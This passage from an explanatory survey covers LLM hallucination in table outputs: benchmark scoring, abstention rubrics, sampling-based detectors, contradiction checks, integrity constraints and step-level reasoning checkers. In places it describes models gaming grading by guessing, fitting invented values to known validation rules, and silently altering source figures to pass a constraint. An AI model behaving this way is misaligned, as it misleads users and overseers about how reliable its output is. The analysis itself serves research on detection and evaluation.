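The proof works for any set of outputs that divides into valid ones and errors, so it also covers table rows. This extension follows from the theorem, not from a published study of tables. Suppose a model must fill in Porto's opening year and headcount from memory, with 30 plausible years and 500 plausible headcounts. If either cell may be null, there are 31 × 501 = 15,531 possible rows. Four are valid: the fully correct row, the two rows with one correct value and one null, and the row with two nulls. The other 15,527 contain at least one false cell. The |V|/|E| term is then about 0.0003, so it hardly weakens the bound. If only one web page in the training data gives the headcount, that fact is a singleton, like a birthday that appears in one obituary.

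Forcing the output to fit a schema does not lower this bound. Constrained decoding removes malformed outputs, which the theorem already excludes because its set contains only plausible rows.

The bound fails for a column with two possible values, such as whether a plant is open. With null allowed, such a cell has two valid outputs and one error, so the formula subtracts 2 and guarantees nothing. If the schema forbids null, a separate theorem for multiple-choice questions with C options applies:

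`error rate ≥ 2(1 − 1/C) × lowest achievable misclassification rate`

With two options, the model errs at least as often as the best classifier obtainable from any setting of its parameters. This version of the bound doesn't require the model to be calibrated.

The singleton theorem matters less when the user supplies the Corvo text, because the model can copy the headcounts. The manager's name isn't in the text, so the model still has to guess it or write null.

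### Why grading rewards guessing

After pretraining, developers train a model further to be helpful and accurate, and they could also teach it to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 60% sure of the figure 110 therefore has an expected score of 0.6 if it writes the figure and zero if it leaves the cell empty. Even guessing a birthday at random has an expected score of 1/365. Of ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, only WildBench gave any credit for expressing uncertainty.

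On the SimpleQA question set, OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it got more than three-quarters of its answers wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained. Extraction benchmarks can also encourage models to guess rather than abstain. For example, the value accuracy formula in the Structured Output Benchmark gives no credit for a wrong value or for a null where the reference has a value.

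As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose an "open rubric", in which the question includes the number of points the model loses for an error. To test it, they first gave four models the 4,326 SimpleQA questions with no rubric. They then added a check for doubtful answers, in which each model answered twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and gave the first answer if they did or abstained if they didn't.

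| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with check | Score with errors at −1 | Same score with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The check reduced every model's accuracy but raised every score that penalised errors, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. Even without the check, stating the penalty in the question raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18.

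The researchers report that, with open rubrics, the check helped at every penalty, including zero. The zero-penalty result is weaker evidence because the procedure there chose the better of two answers instead of abstaining. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, even though the question included the penalty, so they would have scored higher by answering nothing. *I-CALM* (2026) takes a similar approach that also leaves the model unchanged, combining stated payoffs with instructions to be humble and truthful.

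### Objections to the incentive account

*Incentives or Ontology?* (Ackermann and Emanuilov, 2025) makes the most sweeping objection. It argues that a transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, only continues text and cannot detect when it lacks a fact. In this view, the model's probabilities reflect how common a wording is, so rewards can change the style of its guesses but can't stop it guessing. The paper proposes an external "Licensing Oracle" that checks each claim against a structured store of facts and blocks those that fail. Ackermann and Emanuilov report that it prevented all false answers in their own experiments.

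Ackermann and Emanuilov are right that a high probability is not the same as knowledge, and an external check is useful where a complete store exists. But "I don't know" is also text, and a model can learn when to produce it, as they concede. The models in the *Nature* experiment abstained more often as the stated penalty rose. Ackermann and Emanuilov also overlook half of the account they criticise, since Kalai and colleagues trace the origin of hallucinations to pretraining, before any benchmark rewards a guess.

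*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that the 2025 analysis names two causes of hallucination, a model's inability to recall a fact and the reward for answering anyway, but doesn't separate them empirically. The *Nature* experiment doesn't separate them either. It shows that scoring affects which methods look good, but the researchers didn't train models under different scoring rules and compare their hallucinations.

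Abstaining also loses correct answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and found that cutting errors to 5% meant discarding 52% of its valid answers. Calibration alone doesn't prevent this. A model that gives every answer 75% confidence and is right 75% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) observes that a system that abstains on every input never hallucinates. Such a system would fill a table with nulls, which would avoid invented values but make the table useless.

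### Comparing repeated answers

If a guess changes from one attempt to the next, software can look for the changes without any source or reference. SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul, Liusie and Gales introduced in 2023, does this in four steps:

1. The model answers the request.
2. The software sends the same request several more times, with random sampling turned on.
3. It compares each sentence of the original answer with each new sample. In one version, a language model judges whether the sample supports the sentence, with 0 for yes and 1 for no.
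4. It averages these values. A score near 1 suggests a hallucination.

Suppose ten samples of Porto's staff count give 110 six times, 130 three times and 120 once. If the original table contains 130, seven of the ten samples differ from it, so the score is 0.7. If it contains 110, four differ and the score is 0.4.

Semantic entropy, the method of Farquhar and colleagues, measures how widely the answers are spread. The software samples several answers and groups those that mean the same thing, placing two answers together if each entails the other. In a numeric column, "110" and "one hundred and ten" belong to one group. It then takes each group's share of the samples, p, and computes the entropy:

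`H = −Σ p ln p`

For the ten samples, the shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1:

`H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90 nats`

A nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural. Ten different answers would give the maximum, about 2.30 nats, and ten identical answers would give zero. The entropy of 0.90 describes the question, so it is the same whether the final table contains 110 or 130, whereas SelfCheckGPT scores the particular value.

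If the model writes the same wrong value, such as 130, in all ten answers, semantic entropy is also zero, and SelfCheckGPT gives the false cell its best score, 0. Both methods detect confabulations but miss errors that the model repeats every time.

To apply either method to a whole table, the software has to match rows across samples, again by city instead of by identifier. It can also treat the existence of a row as a claim. If the Madrid plant appears in only two of ten samples, its absence from the other eight counts as disagreement, even if the two versions are identical. This adaptation is straightforward but, like the extension of the theorem, it is derived from the text methods.

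### What uncertainty detectors find

Kim and colleagues' October 2026 audit of 91 papers from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025 also examined whether researchers separate hallucination from uncertainty. By their count, 23% of the papers both define hallucination as a factual or confident error and treat detecting it as distinct from estimating uncertainty. Their table lists 25 papers, or 27%, that make this distinction regardless of how they define hallucination. The larger count is generous because it includes papers that acknowledge the difference without acting on it.

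They also tested 14 detection and mitigation methods, including SelfCheckGPT, on factual questions put to two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. To classify each wrong answer, they tried up to 30 paraphrases of the question with different instructions and sampling settings. An error was recoverable (their "semantic illusion") if any attempt corrected it, and persistent (their "confabulation") if none did and the model never expressed doubt. If no attempt corrected the error but the model did express doubt, they counted it as expressed uncertainty.

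The seven detectors based on uncertainty gave their highest average hallucination score, 0.61, to questions on which the model could already express uncertainty. Persistent errors averaged 0.54 and recoverable ones 0.43. A benchmark that counts the first group as hallucinations will therefore overstate how well these detectors work.

When the researchers added an instruction that allowed the model to answer "I don't know", persistent errors fell from 36% to 4% of wrong answers. Part of that drop follows from the definition, since a single expression of doubt is enough to reclassify a question. The detectors missed half of the persistent errors that remained. Their miss rates had standard deviations of 21 to 34 percentage points, so the averages are a poor guide to any one method. Methods that used the model's internal states detected persistent errors better than methods that used its wording.

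The way researchers grade answers can inflate a detector's score too. Many experiments decide whether an answer is correct by counting the words it shares with a reference. If the reference is "110" and the model writes "Corvo's Porto plant employs 110 people", only one of six words matches. The overlap score (F1) is 0.29, so a grader with a cut-off of 0.3 marks the correct answer wrong, and a detector that only flags long answers gets credit for catching an error. Conversely, if the reference is the full sentence, an answer with 130 in place of 110 matches five of six words and passes. A detector's results are therefore only as reliable as the grading, and for table cells it is safer to compare the values themselves.

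### Confidence in single fields

A reviewer of structured output needs to know which fields to check. In *Real-Time Error Detection for LLM Structured Outputs*, Goh and Mueller (2025) compared ways of scoring individual fields on four datasets, with outputs from five models. In one example, an invoice dated 12 February 2024 is for $1,530.00, but the extracted record has the date 31 February and the amount 1530.50. Their software scored the vendor's name 0.99 and the currency 0.98, but the date 0.03 and the amount 0.16. A calendar check would have caught the wrong date but not the wrong amount, which is a valid number.

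Goh and Mueller report that their software was better than a language model acting as judge at ranking wrong fields below right ones. Judging each field in a separate request worked better than judging all of them at once, but it required many more requests. Scoring whole records by the probability that the model assigned to its own words gave inconsistent results, and some providers don't disclose that probability. Their employer, Cleanlab, sells the software and created the datasets, so the comparison needs independent confirmation.

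Their measure, AUROC, depends only on the order of the scores. A detector can rank every wrong field below every right one and still give scores that don't correspond to probabilities. A score of 0.75 therefore can't be read as a 75% chance that the field is right unless someone has confirmed this on similar records.

### When a cell should stay empty

The open rubric extends naturally to tables, with null as the way to abstain. A correct cell earns 1 point, a null earns 0 and a wrong cell loses L points. To make a model answer only when its confidence exceeds a threshold t, the penalty must be:

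`L = t / (1 − t)`

A threshold of 0.75 gives a penalty of 3. (Kalai and colleagues printed 2 in their preprint, but their formula gives 3, as in the *Nature* version.) If the model has 0.6 confidence in a value, writing it has an expected score of:

`0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−3) = −0.6`

Leaving the cell empty scores 0, so it should stay empty. If the confidence estimate came from the ten samples for Porto, in which 110 appeared six times, this rule would remove a correct figure. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm an error would do. Kalai and colleagues contrast an invented expansion of an acronym with a wrong figure for how much weight a lift can carry. By the same reasoning, each column in a table may need its own threshold.

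With this rule, a null may mean either that the source gives no value or that the model was unsure of one, so a second field can record the reason:

`{"city": "Porto", "staff": null, "staff_status": "uncertain"}`

The scoring also has to distinguish these cases. In an extraction task, the nulls for the Corvo plants' managers are correct and should earn the full point.

Some cells, such as keys, can't be null, so a model that is uncertain whether the Madrid plant exists must either include its row or leave it out. Under the closed-world assumption, a missing row means that the plant doesn't exist, so the model can't abstain by leaving the row out.

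## Outputs that contradict themselves

This section defines a hallucination as output whose claims cannot all be true together. The faulty Corvo tables give the Lisbon plant 240 staff, the Porto plant 130 and the whole company 350. The request requires the total to equal the sum of the plants' staff, so the figures can't all be right. A reader can work this out from the tables and the rule, without the source text, a search or a second answer from the model.

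When claims contradict each other, at least one must be false and all of them may be, but the contradiction alone doesn't show which. In *Self-Contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT describe the computer scientist William T. Freeman. One sentence gave his birth date as 15 August 1955, and another gave his birth year as 1960. Wikipedia gives 1957, so both were wrong. The researchers annotated ChatGPT's contradictions and judged both sentences false in 63.1% of them.

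The proof works only if the claims are about the same thing. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) counts two claims in an answer as contradictory only if they concern the same object, time and way of measuring, and the answer does not withdraw either of them or offer it as an alternative. "Porto employs 110 people" and "Porto employed 130 people last year" are compatible because they concern different times.

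### Within an answer, between turns and between samples

When an output contradicts itself, the reader can see both conflicting claims. Some graders check only for such contradictions. *TVIR* (2026) instructs a language model judging research reports to count contradictions and ignore whether the statements are true.

A model that changes its answer during a conversation may be correcting itself. If a user points out that the Porto figure is out of date, the model should replace it. A model that openly withdraws a correct answer under pressure doesn't contradict itself by the strict conditions either, although its new answer is false.

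When a model answers the same question several times, each output may be internally consistent but contradict the others. These contradictions are evidence about how reliably the model can state the fact, which semantic entropy also measures, but a user who receives only one output cannot see them.

### Asking for the same sentence twice

Mündler and colleagues looked for conflicts between samples, using only two sentences at a time:

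1. The model writes a description of a person, place or thing.
2. For each sentence, software extracts a triple, such as (he, was born, on 15 August 1955), and removes the last part.
3. The model receives the preceding text and the incomplete triple, and writes a new sentence that fills the gap.
4. A language model explains whether the two sentences conflict, then answers yes or no.

The incomplete triple keeps the new sentence on the same subject but leaves the model to supply the fact. If asked to rephrase the original sentence, the model would mostly repeat its fact, and if asked to continue the text, it could change the subject.

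The researchers collected 360 descriptions of 30 subjects. The method produced a contradiction for 15.7% of GPT-4's sentences, 17.7% of ChatGPT's, 19.0% of Llama 2 70B's and 22.9% of Vicuna 13B's. The researchers had specifically asked for the second sentence in each contradictory pair, so these rates don't measure how often a sentence in an ordinary answer conflicts with the rest of it.

With ChatGPT as the judge, the F1 score for detecting contradictions ranged from 78.6% to 83.7%, depending on which model had written the text. Vicuna, a weaker judge, found only a quarter of the contradictions in ChatGPT's text. All these models are long out of date, but whatever the model, looking for contradictions can catch errors that a fact-checker would probably miss. The researchers could not verify 35.2% of ChatGPT's contradictions against Wikipedia or a web search.

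After finding a conflict, the software removes the disputed detail, leaving only the statement that Freeman was born in the United States. The equivalent in a table would be to replace the cell's value with a null. Removing the detail can delete a true claim, because one of the two sentences was true in 36.9% of ChatGPT's contradictions, and the true one may have been the original.

The method compares only sentences written for the same position, so it would not compare the number of staff at one plant with a total stated elsewhere. It also misses any false claim that the model repeats. *A statistical measure of trust in generative AI* (2026) makes the same objection to self-contradiction methods in general, because many factual errors produce no internal conflict.

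### Newer tests of samples, conversations and stories

In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) identify two harmless reasons why a model's answers to the same question can disagree. The question may be ambiguous, or the model may have no preference between the answers. To rule out both, they wrote 175 short, clear questions that were high-stakes or had an obviously desirable answer. They sampled each model 20 times per question and had Claude Opus 4.8 sort the answers into mutually incompatible positions.

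The researchers use the same formula as semantic entropy, but they group answers that can all be true together instead of answers that have the same meaning. For example, "Freeman was born in 1957" and "Freeman was born in the United States" have different meanings but count as one position. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI averaged the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question. By contrast, a version of GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code, using other researchers' recipe, gave five incompatible answers when asked who it was. The researchers designed the test to catch only glaring conflicts, so the low average doesn't show that current models are always consistent.

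*Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) asked several models 270 computer security questions, ten times each. GPT 5.5 answered 97.0% of them consistently, Claude 4.7 92.2% and Qwen 3 89.6%. A model's answers to a question counted as consistent if they supported one another more than they conflicted, so some of these sets of answers may still have included contradictory advice.

*MultiChallenge* (2025) includes 50 conversations that test whether a model stays consistent with what it wrote earlier. In one, the model tells a user to connect an e-reader to Wi-Fi and then register it. The user later says that, with Wi-Fi connected, all that remains is to choose a book. Most leading models of the time agreed, contradicting the earlier instruction to register the device. Scale Labs' *MultiChallenge Update* (March 2026) reports that newer models had improved at remembering instructions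 and details but still struggled with this kind of consistency.

Open pressure has an even larger effect on some models. In *Certainty robustness* (2026), the user responds to an answer with "You are wrong!" Claude Sonnet 4.5 then dropped from 131 correct answers to 49, abandoning 93 right answers and correcting 11 wrong ones. Gemini 3 Pro dropped only from 169 to 166. A checker that looked only for unacknowledged contradictions could miss these failures to keep a correct answer.

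Some contradictions are hard to detect because no word reverses the earlier claim. *RankJudge* (2026), a test of automated judges, includes deliberate examples in its conversations. In one pattern, a "primary factor" becomes "one of several factors" in a later turn.

Stories are a useful test because their characters are invented, so there are no facts to check, but the plot can still contradict itself. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Stories*, wrote 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words and counted the inconsistencies per 10,000 words. GPT-5 with reasoning had the lowest rate, 0.113, compared with 0.520 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.447 for MiniMax-M1-80k. Errors increased roughly in proportion to length. The contradicted fact typically appeared in the first third of a story, and the contradiction came around the middle.

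The true rates are probably higher, because Li and colleagues' detector found 550 of 1,000 errors planted in stories. Two professional web novelists found 171. But the count includes faults that aren't contradictions, such as shifts in tone, and the detector can't distinguish a mistake from a surprise ending.

### Claims that conflict only in combination

A checker that compares claims two at a time would miss the contradiction in the Corvo figures. Lisbon's 240, Porto's 130 and the total of 350 conflict only when all three are compared together.

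Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, test for this kind of conflict. Their benchmark has 390 sets of premises, each with several related questions. A model must decide whether the premises prove a statement, disprove it or leave it unknown. Software translates the premises and answers into logical formulas and combines them:

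`B = premises ∧ answer₁ ∧ answer₂ ∧ … ∧ answerₙ`

A solver, a program that searches for a way to make every formula true, then tests B. If no way exists, it returns a group of answers that conflict, and the language model revises as few of them as possible. This procedure raised the share of question sets without a contradiction from 0.56 to 0.94, which is unsurprising because it removes the contradictions that the score measures. Accuracy on individual questions changed little and sometimes fell slightly below that of ordinary step-by-step prompting, so consistent answers were not much more likely to be right.

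### Constraints as definitions of contradiction

The checker has to decide whether two sentences conflict in prose, but a database designer defines what counts as a conflict in advance by writing integrity constraints. The checks on Corvo below extend the text definition to tables that a model fills in.

If Plant had a "country" column, the functional dependency from city to country would be:

`for all rows r, s in Plant: if r.city = s.city, then r.country = s.country`

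The rule for Corvo's total is:

`for every row c in Company: c.total_staff = Σ p.staff, over all rows p in Plant with p.company_id = c.company_id`

For C1, the right-hand side is 240 + 130 = 370, but total_staff is 350. Madrid's 90 staff don't count towards the sum because that row has the company_id C9.

Constraints can apply at four levels:

| Level | Example of a rule | Violations in the faulty tables |
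|---|---|---|
| Within a cell | staff is not negative | none |
| Within a row | a plant that has not opened yet has no staff | none |
| Between rows | no two plants share a plant_id | none |
| Between tables | every company_id in Plant exists in Company | Madrid's C9 has no matching row |
| Between tables | total_staff equals the sum of the plants' staff | 350 against 370 |

Strictly speaking, a rule for a single cell doesn't detect self-contradiction, because a staff figure of −20 conflicts with the rule rather than with another claim. Both violations in the example involve two tables, so checking each table separately isn't enough.

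Changing Porto's figure to 110, Lisbon's to 220 or the total to 370 would each satisfy the sum rule. Only the first agrees with the source, but the sum rule gives no reason to prefer it. The foreign key violation could be repaired by deleting the Madrid row, adding a company C9 or changing C9 to C1, though the last would raise the sum for Corvo to 460. A missing company is a contradiction only if the Company table is supposed to be complete. Under an open-world assumption, C9 could be a real company that nobody has entered yet.

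No constraint catches Ana Reis. Her name is a valid text value, and nothing else in the tables depends on it.

### Why column order matters

The published measurements concern synthetic tables, which imitate the statistics of a real table without reproducing its records. Companies use them to test software or share data without exposing anyone's details. The people in these tables are invented, so a checker can't look them up, but their records still have to make sense. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *A Comprehensive Survey of Synthetic Tabular Data Generation* that a synthetic table can match the real table's distribution and still contain negative ages or children marked as married.

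A language model writes a row one value at a time, with each value depending on those before it. GReaT, an influential method, trains the model on rows whose columns are in random order. In *Why LLMs Are Bad at Synthetic Table Generation*, Xu, Yousuf and colleagues (2024) argue that the random order makes functional dependencies harder to learn.

Suppose a table lists US states and their official birds. If the state comes first, the model only has to recall one bird. If the bird comes first and it is a cardinal, seven states fit. In theory the order makes no difference, because both orders describe the same joint probability:

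`P(state) × P(bird | state) = P(bird) × P(state | bird)`

A model trained on random column orders has to learn each relation in every direction from the same limited data. A table with 15 columns has about 1.3 trillion possible orders.

Permutation-aided fine-tuning (PAFT) uses software to find the dependencies between columns in the real table, then uses them to set one fixed column order. If one column determines another, PAFT puts the determining column first. If two columns jointly determine a third, as latitude and longitude determine a state, PAFT puts the third before the other two. The model then generates a state first and coordinates to match.

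With the same small language model, PAFT reduced the share of coordinates in the wrong state from 8.2% to 2.9%. The rate fell from 22.3% to 3.4% for West Virginia, which has an irregular border, and from 0.5% to zero for nearly rectangular Colorado. A better order therefore helps, but it doesn't guarantee that the rule will hold.

The paper's title overstates the case against language models. GReaT broke the rules less often than the other kinds of generator in most of the paper's tests and tied for the lowest rate in the rest. In *Evaluating Inter-Column Logical Relationships in Synthetic Tabular Data Generation*, Long, Xu and Brintrup (2025) found that GReaT also did better than three other neural generators on an e-commerce dataset. It kept 98.0% of hierarchical relations, such as which country a city is in, and satisfied 97.4% of checks on dates and arithmetic. For CTGAN, an older kind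 of neural network, both figures were about 39%. SMOTE, a much simpler method that interpolates between real rows, kept slightly more of the hierarchical relations than GReaT (98.1%) but satisfied only 87.0% of the other checks.

### Four generators and one dependency

Adult, a widely used table of US census records, has one column for a person's highest qualification and another for a number representing the corresponding years of education. The real table contains exactly 16 distinct pairs of these values. In *Synthesis Without Training*, Zhao, Raheem and colleagues (2026) generated 32,561 rows with each of four methods and counted the rows whose pair does not occur in the real table.

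| Generator | Distinct pairs | Violating rows |
|---|---|---|
| TabTreeFormer | 16 | 61.104% |
| TabDiff | 30 | 0.190% |
| REaLTabFormer | 19 | 0.009% |
| GenScript | 16 | 0% |

The rate of 0.009% amounts to three rows. Zhao, Raheem and colleagues argue that such rare violations can be worse than common ones, because spot checks miss them and they surface later, when other software uses the column. Standard quality scores don't reveal the violations. TabTreeFormer had thousands of times as many as REaLTabFormer, yet it scored higher (0.972 versus 0.930) on a measure of how well each generator preserved relations between pairs of columns.

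TabTreeFormer's result also illustrates the difference between contradiction and falsehood. If all 16 qualifications appear in its output, the 16 distinct pairs match each qualification with exactly one number. The table would then satisfy the functional dependency even though the pairs were wrong. A checker could find that error only by comparing the generated pairs with the real ones.

GenScript, the researchers' own system, has no violations because it generates tables with an ordinary program that enforces rules. A language model proposes the rules from a statistical summary of the real table, and software tests them on the real rows. A coding agent then writes the program, which calculates dependent values and rejects any row that breaks another rule. The tables can still be poor. On CoverType, a dataset about forests, a classifier trained on GenScript's output scored 0.467 on real data,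 where random guessing scores 0.5. The program had assigned each row's forest type without regard to the features that determine it.

### Finding and repairing violations automatically

Few tables come with a complete list of their rules. *LLM-TabLogic* (2025), also by Long, Xu and Brintrup, uses a language model to infer the relations between columns from their names and descriptions. A model can also invent a plausible but false rule, so other systems test each proposed rule against data.

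Zhao, Guan and Liu (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Synthetic Tabular Data Generation via Inter-Column Constraint Discovery with LLM Agents*, describe the fullest version of this:

1. A language model receives column descriptions, summary statistics and 100 sample rows.
2. It proposes rules in a form that software can run: equations such as subtotal = price × quantity, inequalities such as delivery time ≥ order time, and lists of permitted combinations.
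3. Software tests each rule on every real row to which it applies and keeps it if no more than 0.5% of them break it.
4. If a rule fails, the model receives up to 20 counterexamples and can revise the rule three times.

A separate program then repairs the output of any generator. It replaces forbidden combinations, recalculates one column in each broken equation, and finally changes numbers as little as possible to satisfy the inequalities. The order matters because a later repair can undo an earlier one. When the researchers swapped the last two steps on a basketball dataset, violations remained in 24 of 36 trials.

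Before repair, between 98% and 100% of the generated rows in the datasets with equations violated at least one equation. Generators that draw each number from a distribution will rarely produce values that satisfy an exact product. Repair removed every measured violation on all seven datasets. Models trained on the repaired tables predicted real outcomes better on four datasets and only slightly worse on the other three.

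The system covers only rules between columns within a row, not the format of single cells, uniqueness across rows or links between tables, so it would find neither violation in the Corvo tables. GenScript assigns foreign keys correctly, but its researchers tested this on only one pair of tables, and the competing methods also kept the keys intact once the key column was specified.

Testing a rule on existing data doesn't prove that it is a real rule. Both plants in the correct Corvo table opened after 2018, but a system that treated this as a rule would reject a genuine plant from 2010. The 0.5% tolerance allows for errors in the real data, but it also lets a repair remove rare combinations that were legitimate.

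Repair suits synthetic data because any permitted value is acceptable for an invented person, but a permitted value can still be wrong for a real company.

### Consistent falsehoods and faithful contradictions

A table can satisfy every constraint and be false throughout. Suppose a model returned these tables for Corvo:

| company_id | name | total_staff |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Corvo | 500 |

| plant_id | city | opened | staff | manager | company_id |
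|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Faro | 1998 | 300 | null | C1 |
| P2 | Braga | 2004 | 200 | null | C1 |

The keys are unique, C1 exists and 300 + 200 = 500, but every city, year and staff figure is wrong. A model could easily produce such a table by inventing two plants and adding up their staff. Passing the checks is therefore weak evidence that a table is accurate, particularly if the model had access to the rules and could fit its inventions to them.

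Conversely, a faithful table can break a constraint. Suppose the source had read, "Corvo employs 360 people, 240 in Lisbon and 110 in Porto." A model that copied all three figures would violate the sum rule without inventing anything. The source may contain a misprint, or the rule may be wrong because the other ten people work at a head office. A contradiction therefore proves that a claim is false only if the constraint is true.

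If the model silently changed 360 to 350, its output would satisfy the rule but depart from the source, and nobody would learn of the discrepancy. A safer design keeps the source's figure and records the conflict in a separate field:

`{"name": "Corvo", "total_staff": 360, "conflict": "plant staff sum to 350"}`

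## Reasoning that does not hold together

The faulty Corvo tables correctly give the company 350 staff, even though they give Porto 130 instead of 110. Suppose the model had shown its working for the total as "240 + 130 = 350". The answer is right, but it doesn't follow from the numbers being added. Under this section's definition, a hallucination is a reasoning step that does not follow from earlier steps or from the facts supplied.

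Such steps are now easy to find because many models write out their reasoning step by step, in a reasoning trace, before they answer. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) defines reasoning hallucination in much the same way and includes traces whose final answer looks plausible. *Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for reasoning that is coherent but factually wrong. That would include a trace in which the model misreads Porto's figure as 130 and correctly adds it to 240 to get 370. Under the definition used here, that trace has a false premise but no invalid step.

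### Faults that look alike

| Fault | Written reasoning about Corvo | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid step | "Lisbon employs more people than Porto, so it opened later" | the conclusion doesn't follow |
| False premise | "240 + 130 = 370" | Porto's figure |
| Arithmetic slip | "240 + 110 = 360" | the result |
| Right answer, invalid step | "240 + 130 = 350" | Porto's figure and the addition, which cancel out |
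| Unfaithful explanation | "240 + 110 = 350", when the model had recalled 350 from memory | the account of where the answer came from |

An arithmetic slip is strictly also an invalid step, but it deserves its own row because a calculator can catch it, whereas noticing a wrong choice of operation requires understanding the question. FG-PRM, a step checker described in the 2026 survey, also separates "calculation error" from "logical inconsistency" among its six classes of error.

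A model can use a false premise even when it has learned the correct fact. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) describes models that get such a fact wrong in the middle of a longer chain of reasoning because of the steps around it. For example, a model that answers 110 when asked directly about Porto might still write 130 halfway through a calculation.

*Loki's Dance of Illusions* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines a "procedural hallucination" as a model reaching true statements by flawed reasoning or without proper evidence. Its formula instead tests whether any single item in the training data supports the statements. If one web page gave Lisbon's headcount and another gave Porto's, but no page gave the total, a model that correctly added the two would be hallucinating by this formula. If some page did give the total, a model that arrived at it by guessing would not be.

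Researchers also call an explanation "faithful" if it reflects how the model produced its answer, which is different from being faithful to a source. *Catch Me If You Can* (2025) counts an explanation as hallucinated if it scores at least 4 for plausibility and at most 2 for this kind of faithfulness. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) treats unfaithful explanations and hallucinations as separate problems. Separating them seems better, because an unfaithful explanation can still be a valid argument. Even a reader who has checked the argument can't tell from the text whether the model used it.

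### Whether to call it hallucination

Several surveys list bad logic as a type of hallucination. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* includes "logical inconsistencies" alongside factual and faithfulness errors. *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) has a category of "logic-based hallucinations", in which the facts may be right but the inference is wrong.

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, would reserve the word for false claims about a reference world, such as a document, a database or the state of a web page. Under this definition, a program that operates a website hallucinates if it tries to click a button that doesn't exist, but makes a planning error if it has the page right and chooses a poor sequence of clicks. Farquhar and colleagues, in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, also separate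 systematic failures of reasoning from confabulation, and consider it unhelpful to give such different mechanisms one name.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as a claim. "240 + 130 = 350" is false by the rules of arithmetic, so it is a hallucination even under Liu and colleagues' definition if the reference world includes those rules. In "Porto opened later than Lisbon, so it employs fewer people", both halves are true and only the word "so" is wrong. Whether this counts as a hallucination under their definition depends on how the output is split into claims, which they leave to the designer of each test.

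Both sides largely agree about causes. The 2025 survey attributes factual hallucinations to missing or incorrect knowledge and logic-based ones mainly to trouble combining information, while Liu and colleagues point out that looking up documents doesn't help when the answer has to be inferred. This difference favours a separate name for reasoning failures. If every failed derivation counted as a hallucination, the hallucination rate on a mathematics test would just be the error rate. The argument for the broader use is that a confident but unfounded step misleads a reader in the same way as an unfounded factual claim. But readers can understand that from the term "reasoning error", which also helps developers identify what to fix.

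### Checking one step at a time

A grader who looks only at the final answer gives "240 + 130 = 350" full marks. Process reward models, or step checkers, score each step instead, and researchers often compare them on ProcessBench. As *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes it, this benchmark contains solutions that various language models wrote to problems from four mathematics datasets of increasing difficulty. Human annotators marked the first wrong step in each solution, or marked the solution as fully correct. The checker has to do the same, and its score combines two accuracies:

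`F1 = 2ab / (a + b)`

Here a is the checker's accuracy on solutions that contain an error, and b is its accuracy on correct ones. A checker that approves every solution has a perfect b but an F1 of zero.

ProcessBench stops at the first error. This makes sense because, according to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), a correct step has no clear definition after a wrong one. Once a model has wrongly written 130 for Porto, it can add correctly and get the wrong total, 370, or add incorrectly and get the right one, 350.

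Training a checker requires many labelled steps. A model can produce these labels automatically by finishing the solution many times from a given step and counting how often it reaches the right answer. However, this method can label a bad step correct if later steps repair it. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) therefore instructs a language model to label a step incorrect if later steps had to fix a flaw in it, even when the final answer is right.

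Labels for individual reasoning steps are still useful. *StepWiser* (2025) trained a judge that reasons in writing about each step before giving a verdict. On ProcessBench, it did much better than judges trained only on whether final answers were right. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* trains a checker without any labels. The checker scores possible positions of the first error jointly, which helped most on the more complex problems.

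The remaining error rates are high. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) trained one model to alternate between solving and criticising its own steps. Rewarding accurate criticism raised the share of wrong steps the model caught from 31.6% to 57.3%, and its F1 from 46.4% to 67.4%. Those figures imply that the model also flagged more correct steps as wrong, with its accuracy on correct steps falling from about 87% to 82%. GPT-5-mini supplied the reference verdicts because no human labels existed for these steps.

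Sun and colleagues instead examine the model's internal state. At several late layers, their software converts this state into a prediction of the next word and measures how far it is from the final prediction. The average difference across a step is its score, and they interpret a high score as deep reasoning and a low one as shallow pattern-matching. In a test on a model with seven billion parameters, they added irrelevant remarks to mathematics problems, and steps where these remarks misled the model had lower scores. But very high scores often marked steps at which the model spoiled correct work. The score therefore does not measure validity by itself, and their detector also uses how much the score fluctuates early on and whether later steps draw on suspicious earlier ones.

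### What a proof checker settles

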